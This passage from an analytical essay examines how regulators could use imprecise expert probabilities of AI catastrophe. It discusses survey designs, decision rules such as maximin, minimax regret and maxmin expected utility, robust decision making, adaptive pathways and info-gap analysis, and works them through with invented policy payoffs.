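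Of 1,255 respondents, 35% said that their first answer was exact, 14% had rounded but then gave a single number, and 47% had a range in mind. The remaining 4% could not be classified. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth were at least 80 points wide. Fewer than 7% had volunteered a range before the interviewer offered the option, so an ordinary survey would have missed most of these ranges.

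Respondents were less likely to have a range in mind when they could set aside one source of uncertainty. Some also gave the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance, and 42% of them had a range in mind. This fell to 25% when the interviewer asked them to suppose that they would never develop dementia, and to 17% when they were asked to suppose that they certainly would. This suggests that much of the imprecision came from not knowing whether they would get dementia, rather than from a dislike of exact numbers.

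Of the respondents in this survey who gave a number and then a range, about three in ten gave a range that didn't contain their original number. An expert's answer of "20%" in an AI survey may therefore not even be a good guess at the middle of their range. Respondents whose first answer was 50% were hardly more likely than the whole sample to have a range in mind (48% against 47%). Though it comes from only one survey, this result counts against reading every 50% in the AI surveys as "no idea".

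The respondents were older Americans thinking about their own health, not specialists forecasting what will happen to humanity. But the more educated respondents were more likely to hold imprecise probabilities, so there is little reason to expect AI researchers to insist on exact ones.

Smithson and Segale found in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* that stating a range doesn't remove the influence of how the outcomes are listed. But when the wording suggested one way of dividing the possibilities and the correct way was different, some participants in their two studies widened their range to cover both, which a single number can't do. An AI expert torn between starting points of 20% (one outcome in five) and 50% (catastrophe or no catastrophe) might answer "20% to 50%" for this reason, and the width would then reflect the question more than the evidence about AI.

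### Separating a sharp 20% from "1% to 60%"

An AI survey could ask the usual question and then the dementia survey's follow-up. Experts who say that their 20% was rounded or approximate would give a best guess and the lowest and highest probabilities they consider defensible. Keeping the best guess makes the results comparable with older surveys. Lyon (2017) develops a model of belief that combines exact and imprecise probabilities. The form should explain that the range is for the probability itself. The percentiles in the LEAP surveys give a range for a quantity, such as a share of work hours, and experts used to them could easily confuse the two.

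An expert's ranges for the five outcomes have to be consistent with each other. The lowest probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and the highest can't add up to less. If an expert gives "at least 25%" to all five, the lowest probabilities add up to 125%, and the form can flag the mistake immediately.

Some experts will find it hard to state limits, or will round them to 5% and 50% out of habit. Comparing a catastrophe with a draw from an urn is easier. In the survey, experts would say whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from each of several urns with different shares of red balls, and they could answer "can't say".

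| Share of red balls | Expert with exactly 20% | Expert with 1% to 60% | Expert with no basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Catastrophe more likely | Catastrophe more likely | Can't say |
| 10% | Catastrophe more likely | Can't say | Can't say |
| 30% | Catastrophe less likely | Can't say | Can't say |
| 50% | Catastrophe less likely | Can't say | Can't say |
| 70% | Catastrophe less likely | Catastrophe less likely | Can't say |

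All three experts might write 20% on the present form. The choice of urns could influence the answers, as the list of rare events may have done in the "1 in X" survey, so different experts should see different urns. Some experts might also choose "Can't say" to avoid thinking. A few questions with well-known answers, such as the chance of rolling a six, would show who chooses it for everything.

The results would need a different summary, because averaging the best guesses would discard the ranges. For any threshold that matters to a regulator, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, the survey could report the share of experts whose range is entirely above it, the share whose range is entirely below it, and the share whose range includes it. Such a survey could show how many of the 38% of AI researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more would rule out a chance below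 10%.

Splitting the experts at random in two ways would help show what the widths of their ranges mean. First, half of them could answer some questions assuming that a particular uncertainty has been resolved, for example that governments have reached an effective agreement on AI safety. If their ranges were much narrower than the other half's, that uncertainty would be a large part of what the experts don't know. Second, half could see "extremely bad" as one outcome, while the other half see it divided into two and give ranges for each part and for the total. If the two groups' ranges for the total differed, part of their width or position would come from how the outcomes were listed.

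## Which policy is best when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

A regulator who learns that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 60% still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed many rules for choosing without a trusted probability distribution, and the rules often disagree. Suppose a government can choose among three policies with these payoffs:

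| Policy | Good | Middling | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 10 | −200 |
| Staged licensing | 70 | 15 | −80 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The columns show how advanced AI could turn out, and the policy determines how much society gains or loses in each case. Under staged licensing, developers need a permit for each more capable system, which gives up some of the benefits but limits the damage. A halt still loses 20 in the catastrophic case, perhaps because developers in other countries continue. The numbers are made up, and they affect the results as much as the choice of rule does.

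One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025) note in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree on discarding dominated options, but that no single way of choosing among the rest is best. Here each policy is the best in one column, so none is dominated. But if the regulator could rule out catastrophe, both other policies would dominate the halt.

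### Rules that use only the payoffs

The simplest rule gives each of the K outcomes the same probability. If u(a, k) is the payoff of policy a in outcome k, the regulator picks the policy with the highest value of

[u(a, 1) + … + u(a, K)] / K

Anyone who accepts the strong principle of indifference and maximises expected utility will choose staged licensing, but Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the equal split "essentially arbitrary". The split also depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the regulator listed extinction and other catastrophes separately, with the same payoffs for both, together they would get 50% and the halt would have the highest expected utility.

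*Maximin* picks the policy with the best worst case, which is the highest min_k u(a, k). It selects the halt, which can't lose more than 20. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in 1950.

Leonard Savage found Wald's rule too pessimistic and suggested *minimax regret* in 1951. The regret of a policy in an outcome is its distance from the best policy for that outcome:

R(a, k) = max_b u(b, k) − u(a, k)

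The regulator picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With no new rules, a catastrophe leaves society 180 worse off than a halt would have. With a halt, a good outcome leaves society 100 worse off than no new rules would have. Licensing never leaves society more than 60 worse off than the best policy would have, so the regulator picks licensing.

| Policy | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
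|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | −30 | −200 | 180 |
| Staged licensing | 1.7 | −80 | 60 |
| Halt | −6.7 | −20 | 100 |

Manski defends minimax regret because it limits how far a decision can fall short of the best one available. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets the largest regret as the most a policymaker could have to pay if required to compensate people for every wrong decision. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policies tested against several model structures and finds that accounting for uncertainty about the models favors faster emissions cuts. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, though the two agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best achievable payoff is the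 same in every possible state of the world.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the worst and best payoffs:

α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff)

where α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. No new rules wins if α is below 0.20, staged licensing between 0.20 and 0.54, and the halt above 0.54. The rule makes the regulator's attitude explicit but gives no advice on what it should be. It also ignores everything between the two extremes, so changing the middling payoff of no new rules from 10 to −190 would make no difference.

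### How precisely must the regulator know the probability?

A regulator may not need a special rule if rough knowledge of the probability is enough. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, and split the rest equally between the good and middling outcomes. The expected payoffs are then

no new rules: 55 − 255p

staged licensing: 42.5 − 122.5p

halt: −20p

Setting the first two equal gives p = 12.5/132.5, or 9.4%. Setting the last two equal gives p = 42.5/102.5, or 41.5%.

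| Chance of catastrophe | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 9.4% | No new rules |
| 9.4% to 41.5% | Staged licensing |
| Above 41.5% | Halt |

The regulator only needs to know which of these three ranges p lies in. Two experts might both answer 20% on a survey. If one of them thinks p is between 10% and 40%, that settles the choice, even if the expert can't say whether 15% or 35% is closer. If the other's range is 1% to 60%, any of the three policies could still be best.

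The details of a survey can change which policy is best if they move the probability across a threshold. The AI researchers' mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome on the list of five, and 16.2% when a separate question asked about extinction or disempowerment. With these invented payoffs, no new rules is the better policy at 9%, with an expected payoff of 32.1 compared with 31.5 for licensing. At 16.2%, licensing is better, with 22.7 compared with 13.7. Choosing the wrong policy at 9% would reduce the expected payoff only slightly, because 9% is close to the threshold.

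Sunstein recommends a similar method, *breakeven analysis*, when the benefits of a regulation are uncertain but have known limits. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it without working out how likely each figure is. The method can't settle cases where both costs and benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion.

The thresholds depend on the assumed payoffs and on how the remaining probability is divided between the good and middling outcomes. If all three catastrophe payoffs were ten times as large, the thresholds would fall from 9.4% and 41.5% to 1.0% and 6.6%. If all the remaining probability went to the good outcome, they would rise to 20% and 54%. If it all went to the middling outcome, having no new rules would never be the best policy, and the halt would be best above 20%. So even a reliable figure for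 p may not settle which policy is best if experts disagree about how good the alternative to catastrophe is.

The calculation also treats p as the same under every policy. Licensing might make a catastrophe less likely as well as less damaging, in which case each policy would need its own p. Most surveys ask for the chance of catastrophe without specifying a policy. The two scenarios in the Delphi study come closer to the separate estimates a regulator needs.

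*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model of economic growth to calculate how low the risk from AI must be for society to develop it. In its baseline, AI raises growth to 30% a year, people discount the future at 3% a year, and they are moderately averse to risk. If AI could cause extinction only at the moment it takes over, society should develop it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. In a second version, the immediate risk is tiny, but AI that people can't correct could cause a catastrophe 50 years later. Society should then develop AI only if the chance that it is uncorrectable is below 1.2%.

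If the 0.28% threshold is right, much of the dispute among experts about extinction doesn't affect the decision. The experts' median forecast of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is above the threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is slightly above it. The public's answer in the "1 in X" format, 1 in 30 million, is far below it. The comparison is rough because the forecasts and the model describe somewhat different events, but it shows why small probabilities deserve more care than the choice between 20% and 30%.

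### When the range crosses a threshold

Several rules use a set of probability distributions. The best known is *maxmin expected utility*, from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Like Gärdenfors and Sahlin's procedure, it picks the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest, here over every distribution P in the credal set C:

max_a min_{P in C} [P(1)u(a, 1) + … + P(K)u(a, K)]

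With the remaining probability still split equally, all three expected payoffs fall as p rises, so each is lowest when p is at the top of its range.

| Range for p | No new rules | Staged licensing | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 40% | −47 | −6.5 | −8 | Staged licensing |
| 1% to 60% | −98 | −31 | −12 | Halt |

In this example, the rule means acting on the highest probability in the range. A regulator who builds the range from a survey would therefore follow the most worried expert. If the set contained every possible distribution, the rule would become ordinary maximin.

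Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Two of these matter most. First, someone who is indifferent between two options should never think a mixture of them is worse than either, because mixing is a form of hedging. Second, a preference between two options should stay the same if both are mixed in the same proportion with the same certain payoff. People who meet these and some standard conditions choose as if they were maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. It doesn't follow that this set is the range an expert would state in a survey.

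Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, object that a set inferred in this way mixes what a person believes with how cautious they are. They propose a rule that separates the two. Suppose the regulator considers n possible distributions and gives distribution j a probability μ_j of being the right one. If E_j(a) is the expected payoff of policy a under distribution j, the regulator maximises

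μ₁φ(E₁(a)) + … + μ_nφ(E_n(a))

The μs are second-order probabilities. If φ is a straight line, the regulator averages the expected payoffs with the μs as weights, as in ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, low expected payoffs count for more than high ones, so uncertainty about the right distribution makes a policy less attractive. One convenient form is φ(x) = −e^(−cx)/c, where a larger c means more aversion to ambiguity.

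Suppose one expert says that p is 1%, another says 60%, and the regulator thinks either could equally well be right. Each figure below is the guaranteed payoff that the regulator would consider just as good as the policy.

| Aversion to ambiguity (c) | No new rules | Staged licensing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.8 | 5.1 | −6.1 |
| 0.01 | −48.7 | −1.3 | −6.3 |
| 0.05 | −84.1 | −17.7 | −7.0 |
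| Without limit | −98 | −31 | −12 |

The choice changes from licensing to the halt when c is about 0.019. A regulator with that value would treat an even chance between expected payoffs of 0 and 50 as worth 19, although their average is 25. The last row is the same as maxmin expected utility, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion. The smooth rule allows milder ambiguity aversion, but it needs second-order probabilities, and a regulator with very little evidence may be no better able to supply those than p itself.

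Other rules can permit more than one policy. Isaac Levi's *E-admissibility* permits any policy that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. Peter Walley's *maximality* rejects a policy only if some single alternative does better under every distribution. Both rules permit only licensing if p is between 10% and 40%, licensing and no new rules if it is between 5% and 40%, and all three policies if it is between 1% and 60%. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational when every distribution in the set supports it, and treats the worst-case comparison as a subjective way to decide when the distributions don't all support the same choice.

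Levi's and Walley's tests can differ when experts fall into two camps. Suppose the only figures considered are 5% and 60%. Levi's test would permit both the halt and no new rules, but not licensing, which is second best at each figure. Walley's test would keep licensing, because neither alternative beats it at both figures. If the set also contains every weighted average of the two, as credal sets often do, licensing is the best policy at 30%, so Levi's test permits it too.

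*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which decision rules disagree even though every probability between the two extremes is allowed. A coin has a 28% to 70% chance of landing heads, and one of six bets pays 2.35 whether it lands heads or tails. Maxmin expected utility selects this bet because it has the best worst case. But for any exact chance of heads, some other bet has a higher expected payoff, so Levi's rule rejects it, while Walley's keeps it. Whether this counts against maxmin depends on whether a guaranteed payoff is valuable in itself.

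Permissive rules reflect what the evidence supports, but they can permit more than one policy when a government can adopt only one. Levi and others have considered applying a second rule to the policies that pass the first test (Stewart 2024, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*). If p is between 5% and 40%, Levi's test permits both licensing and no new rules, and maximin then chooses licensing. Maximin alone would choose the halt, which isn't the best policy for any p in that range. Applying maximin second therefore limits caution to choosing among policies that the probabilities can justify.

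### What can go wrong with these rules

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. It would choose the halt even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, or if a good outcome under no new rules were worth a million instead of 100. Critics often object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk, and its defenders reply that the rule is for people who have no probabilities at all. Sunstein accepts this reply, but not when the probability has known limits. If everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, ignoring that range is hard to defend. Since experts can usually rule out some probabilities, maxmin expected utility seems a better way to be cautious than maximin.

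Minimax regret has a different weakness, because an option that the regulator rejects can affect the choice among the others. If the regulator could also subsidise a race to build advanced AI, with payoffs of 300, 0 and −400, the largest regrets would be 380 for the race, 300 for the halt, 230 for licensing and 200 for no new rules. The regulator would then switch from licensing to no new rules.

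This violates what economists call Property α, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed. A defender of the rule can reply that regret is meant to measure missed opportunities, and the race changes what society could have had in a good outcome. That is reasonable if the race was a real possibility, but the rule also means that a lobbyist could change the decision by proposing an extreme policy. A regulator who uses the rule should therefore decide which policies are feasible before calculating regrets.

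Maxmin expected utility can lead a regulator to abandon a plan, and even to avoid information. Suppose the regulator is confident that p is 30% and could commission a study of whether advanced AI systems develop similar goals. The study's two possible results are equally likely, but nobody knows whether similar goals would make catastrophe more or less likely. If the systems do develop similar goals, p could be anything from 5% to 55%. If they don't, p is 60% minus that unknown figure, so it has the same range.

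Before the study, licensing has an expected payoff of 5.75 and the halt −6, so the regulator plans to license. After either result, the worst-case probability is 55%, at which licensing is worth −24.9 and the halt −11, so the regulator halts. Judged before the study, switching to the halt lowers the expected payoff by 11.75, so the regulator would give up as much as that to prevent the study. Dilation causes this reversal, as with White's coin. Troffaes notes that Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against maxmin in sequences of decisions.

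The regulator could avoid the problem by committing to a plan in advance. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin is also consistent over time if the set of distributions has a particular structure and information arrives in a fixed order. Here, the regulator would have to allow every combination of the values p might take after each result, including 55% after both. The range before the study would then be 5% to 55%, and the regulator would choose the halt from the start. This makes the regulator's choices consistent, but only by giving up the confident 30%. Levi's rule permits licensing both before and after the study, though it also permits switching.

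This objection seems less serious for most safety research, because people know which result would be good news. If a test is clearly more likely to find faults in dangerous systems than in safe ones, a failure raises p and a pass lowers it for anyone whose credence is not already 0% or 100%.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner interprets it as maximin with restrictions. In Gardiner's example, quoted by Sunstein, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Without knowing any probabilities, most people would take the second.

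Gardiner borrows three conditions for choosing the cautious option from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so nobody has to take precautions against every imaginable disaster. But this last condition requires some judgment about probability, since calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very unlikely.

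The second condition fails for the invented policies, because a halt gives up 100 in the good outcome. If specialised AI systems still allowed under a halt could provide 95 of that 100, the case for halting would be much stronger. The dispute is then about how much society would lose by being cautious, which may be easier to study than the chance of catastrophe.

Sunstein's objections concern that loss. Avoiding a catastrophe needs no special principle when it means giving up almost nothing, but in most real disputes it means giving up a lot. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate very large gains in money, health and safety. A society that spent heavily on every hazard of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious hazards with a 90% chance of happening. *The Paralyzing Principle* adds that there are risks on all sides, so a principle that forbids every risk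 also forbids doing nothing. For example, if the table had a column for a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop, with a payoff of −300 for the halt and −50 for licensing, maximin would no longer choose the halt.

Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* concludes that the maximin rule is generally a bad idea for regulation but attractive under some conditions. The 2024 article favours it most when one policy's worst case is far worse than the other's and their possible gains are similar. If allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, a ban makes little sense even when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein also thinks strong protection against a real but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe is reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

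Stewart objects to a version of the precautionary principle that always rejects the riskier of two options if its chance of catastrophe is sufficiently greater and not negligible. Stewart proves that this conflicts with ever accepting such an option for its benefits, even when probabilities are imprecise and some outcomes can't be compared. The two requirements contradict each other almost directly, but the proof shows that appealing to deep uncertainty won't rescue a principle that allows no trade-offs. Gardiner's version can avoid the conflict by not applying when the benefits are large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) is more sceptical, and argues that a set of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about precaution better than any single principle.

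Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends maximin for AI, arguing that a majority of experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. The evidence for a majority is mixed. The share was just above half on one of Grace and colleagues' extinction questions and just below half on the more general one. Using the figure to show that the threat is realistic fits Gardiner's principle, but if regulators also trust it as a rough probability, they no longer need maximin. Tokson supported SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. Those requirements are much closer to staged licensing than to the halt that maximin selects here.

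The case for precaution doesn't have to rest on unknown probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak 2023) distinguishes aversion to ambiguity from avoidance of risk and concludes that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. A risk-avoidant regulator gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone who knew that p was 30% might weigh catastrophe as if p were 45% and choose the halt. On this view, better surveys would not remove the reason for caution.

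### Worst-case models of AI regulation

Economists have applied worst-case reasoning to regulating new technologies such as AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer who learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while building it, and who wants to go further than the regulator would. Development can't be undone. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the ways the developer might learn.

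The solution is a fixed fee to take part, no further tax on research, and a hard limit on how far development can go. Below the limit, the developer responds fully to bad news, and if the news is bad enough for the developer to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If harms are rare but extreme, a long period without disasters can keep the developer just hopeful enough to continue when the regulator would have stopped. With an ordinary tax on research and no limit, the regulator's worst-case losses can grow without bound. If the regulator also learns, the limit should change with the regulator's beliefs.

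This supports something like staged licensing, but it doesn't solve the problem of flat expert credences. The regulator and the developer start with the same precise probability that the technology is beneficial, so the only ambiguity is about what the developer will learn. A regulator would still have to choose that starting probability, and the limit depends on it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time should adopt it gradually. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because society would lose more if the technology proved harmful.

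## How can policy be planned so that it can change as evidence arrives?

A regulator who uses a decision rule such as maximin or minimax regret chooses once from a fixed list of policies. A regulator can also adopt a plan that changes as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't need a trusted probability of catastrophe at the start, but has to know what would make the plan fail and how to notice that in time.

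### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. Most policy analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best policy if the forecast is right. RDM starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

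1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, their options and the uncertainties that could matter.
2. Analysts run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions about the future each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate a plan's failures from its successes.
4. The decision-makers weigh the options against each other and revise the plan to deal with its weaknesses. The analysts then test the new version in the same way.

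In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, planned to raise its region's use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan didn't account for climate change. RAND later tested it in 200 futures that differed in climate, economic conditions and how well the agency carried out the plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

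Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10%, the amount reaching the region's aquifers had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce water imports more than expected.

RAND then tested a version with the same early investments, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra early spending on recycling and on storing surplus water for dry years. That plan failed in 25 futures. Making every early improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been the hardest plan to carry out.

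Most of the gain came from being able to change course rather than from a better forecast. But the result assumes that the agency would check every five years and act on what it found. Failing in 25 of 200 futures also doesn't mean a 12.5% chance of failure, because nobody claimed that the 200 futures were equally likely. The agency seems to have found the work useful, since the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *2019 IEUA Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) has another RAND study of its options attached.

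RDM can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, which two government agencies expected to cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The agencies had assumed that Congress would pay for none of these losses. Under almost any other assumption, the insurance saved money. Congress renewed it, and Lempert and colleagues say their analysis played a significant part in the debate, though they are describing their own method.

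Analysts using RDM would use the spread of answers in a flat expert survey to choose which futures to test, without averaging the answers. In the earlier example of three invented policies, the payoffs for a good outcome, a middling outcome and a catastrophe are 100, 10 and −200 with no new rules, 70, 15 and −80 with staged licensing, and 0, 0 and −20 with a halt. Suppose analysts vary the chance of catastrophe from 0 to 60% in steps of ten points, and give the good outcome 25%, 50% or 75% of the remaining probability, which makes 21 futures. A policy fails in a given future if its expected payoff is more than 10 below that of the best policy.

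| Policy | Failures out of 21 | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 14 | Catastrophe at 30% or more, and usually at 20% |
| Staged licensing | 6 | Catastrophe at 60%, at 50% if good outcomes are unlikely, or at 0% if they aren't |
| Halt | 11 | Catastrophe at 20% or less, and usually at 30% |

A regulator who starts with licensing knows to look for evidence that catastrophe is either more likely than not or almost impossible.

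Critics can object that choosing which futures to test brings judgments about probability back in. If the analysts had tested chances of catastrophe from 0 to 6% in steps of one point, the policy of no new rules would have failed in none of the 21 futures, licensing in 9 and the halt in all 21. Testing up to 60% therefore has much the same effect as judging that 60% is a serious possibility. The counts also depend on the definition of failure. If a policy could fall 20 short, instead of 10, before it counted as failing, licensing would fail in only 2 of the original 21 futures. The objection is right about the counts, but it weakens the conditions in the last column less. People with different views of the probability can still use those conditions to see what they would have to believe to prefer another policy.

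### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to plan policies in sequence. Each action has a *tipping point*, at which it no longer meets its objectives. The date when an action reaches this point, its "sell-by date", depends on how the future unfolds. The planner draws the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where the government can switch from one action to another.

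In their sample map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would work for the next hundred years in every scenario. Action B would work for only about five years before the government had to switch again. Action C would work for the whole period in all scenarios but one, so a government that chose it might still have to switch later.

Planning with adaptive pathways removes much of the need to predict dates. A sea wall that can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise will be inadequate once the rise exceeds that, whether in 2060 or 2100. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) explains that the approach arose in the Netherlands after a new set of climate scenarios had forced planners to revise existing plans.

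A *signpost* is information that the government tracks, and a *trigger* is the value of a signpost at which the government takes an action prepared in advance. Some of these actions only defend the existing plan, while others correct it or exploit an unexpected opportunity. If the assumptions behind the plan have clearly failed, the government reassesses the whole plan.

A government might start with staged licensing for AI and track how often dangerous faults get past safety tests. A high rate could trigger a halt, and several years of very low rates could trigger lighter rules. A planner would ask experts what would make licensing stop working and what the first signs would be, because a survey answer such as "a 20% chance of catastrophe" is of little use by itself. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 60% might accept the same triggers, because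 each expects the fault rate to support their view.

A trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose a safeguard must be in force before AI can complete software projects that take a person 160 hours, and that passing the law and hiring inspectors takes 24 months. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every d months, the government must start when AI reaches tasks of

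160 / 2^(24/d) hours

| Doubling time | Task length at which to start |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 hours |
| 8 months | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 2.5 hours |

The model that METR tested in May 2026 usually succeeded on tasks of 3.1 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the government would already have had to start. The right trigger therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress, even though adaptive planning is meant to reduce the need for forecasts. This matters much less for a sea wall, because sea level usually rises slowly enough for planners to have decades of warning.

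Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues reviewed 238 papers and found that adaptive pathways are moving from theory into practice, but that long-term planning and funding remain problems. Wide use doesn't prove that the plans lead to better results. The 2013 paper quotes an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that watching one plan over time can't either without "a competing parallel plan".

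### Info-gap analysis

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim takes a best guess as the starting point and asks how wrong it could be before a policy stopped giving an adequate result. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, gives an early statement of this method, *info-gap analysis*. If the best guess for the chance of catastrophe is p₀ and the regulator needs an expected payoff of at least r, the robustness of policy a is

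the largest h for which EU(a, p) ≥ r at every p between p₀ − h and p₀ + h

The results below are for the three invented policies, with a best guess of 20% and the remaining 80% split equally between the good and middling outcomes.

| Policy | Robustness if the payoff must be at least 0 | Robustness if it must be at least −10 |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Staged licensing | 14.7 points | 22.9 points |
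| Halt | Inadequate even at 20% | 30 points |

A regulator can choose between licensing and the halt without estimating how wrong the 20% is likely to be. One who needs to avoid an expected loss would choose licensing, and one who can accept a loss of 10 would choose the halt.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap analysis examines only possibilities close to the guess. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he calls the method "utterly unsuitable" when the guess is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. Suppose policy A is adequate only if the chance of catastrophe is between 10% and 30%, and policy B is adequate at every chance except those between 22% and 24%. Starting from a guess of 20%, A has a robustness of 10 percentage points and B only 2, so the method ranks A higher, although B is adequate over a much wider range.

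Sniedovich also argues, in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, that info-gap's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin. Ben-Haim replies, in a passage quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), that worst-case methods require someone to specify how wrong the model is, while info-gap can select a policy without this. Both points can be true, because the formula looks for the worst case within a certain distance of the model, but the user sets the required payoff rather than the distance.

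The criticism about the neighbourhood is more serious for a flat survey. It matters little in the table, because the payoffs only fall as catastrophe becomes more likely, and licensing tolerates a higher chance of catastrophe than no new rules whatever the guess. But real AI policy involves many uncertain quantities, and a policy could be safe near the guess and fail for most other values. The method would also have to start from the experts' 20%, whose meaning is in doubt. In a 2013 review quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes and colleagues ask anyone using the method to explain why it should give useful answers in their particular case, which would be difficult for a flat survey.

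### When waiting is worse than acting

Suppose a regulator has a 20% credence that a new technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous and left unrestricted, it will eventually cause an irreversible loss of 100. A permanent ban would cause a loss of 30. In two years, tests will show for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and the regulator will ban or permit it accordingly. A temporary restriction would prevent the irreversible loss until then, but would itself cause a loss of 4.

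Let q be the chance that, without the restriction, a dangerous technology causes the loss before the test results arrive. The expected costs are

waiting without a restriction: 0.20 × [100q + 30(1 − q)] = 6 + 14q

restricting temporarily: 4 + 0.20 × 30 = 10

| Chance that the harm comes first (q) | Wait | Restrict temporarily |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 10 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 10 |
| 50% | 13.0 | 10 |
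| 100% | 20.0 | 10 |

The temporary restriction is better than waiting once q is above about 29%. A permanent ban now would cause a loss of 30, so it is never the best choice here. More generally, if p is the credence that the technology is dangerous, the temporary restriction is better than waiting when the loss it causes is less than 70 × p × q, where 70 is the difference between the irreversible loss and the loss from a ban.

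A flat survey gives estimates of p but not q. If q is 50%, the restriction is worthwhile when p is above 11.4%, so an expert who puts p at 20% would support it and one who puts p at 1% would not. If q is 10%, p has to be above 57%. The amount of warning matters as much as the probability of the danger, and a survey could ask about both.

The case for the temporary measure also depends on how likely the tests are to give a clear answer. If the chance were only 20%, and the regulator would permit the technology if the results were unclear, the expected cost would be 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 20 = 21.2, compared with 20 for permitting it from the start.

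The calculation also assumes that the restriction can be reversed. If there were a 10% chance that the restriction on a safe technology became permanent, the expected loss would rise by 0.10 × 0.80 × 30 = 2.4, and waiting would remain better until q reached 46%. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) accordingly recommends that regulators treat their AI rules as provisional and have the authority to adapt them.

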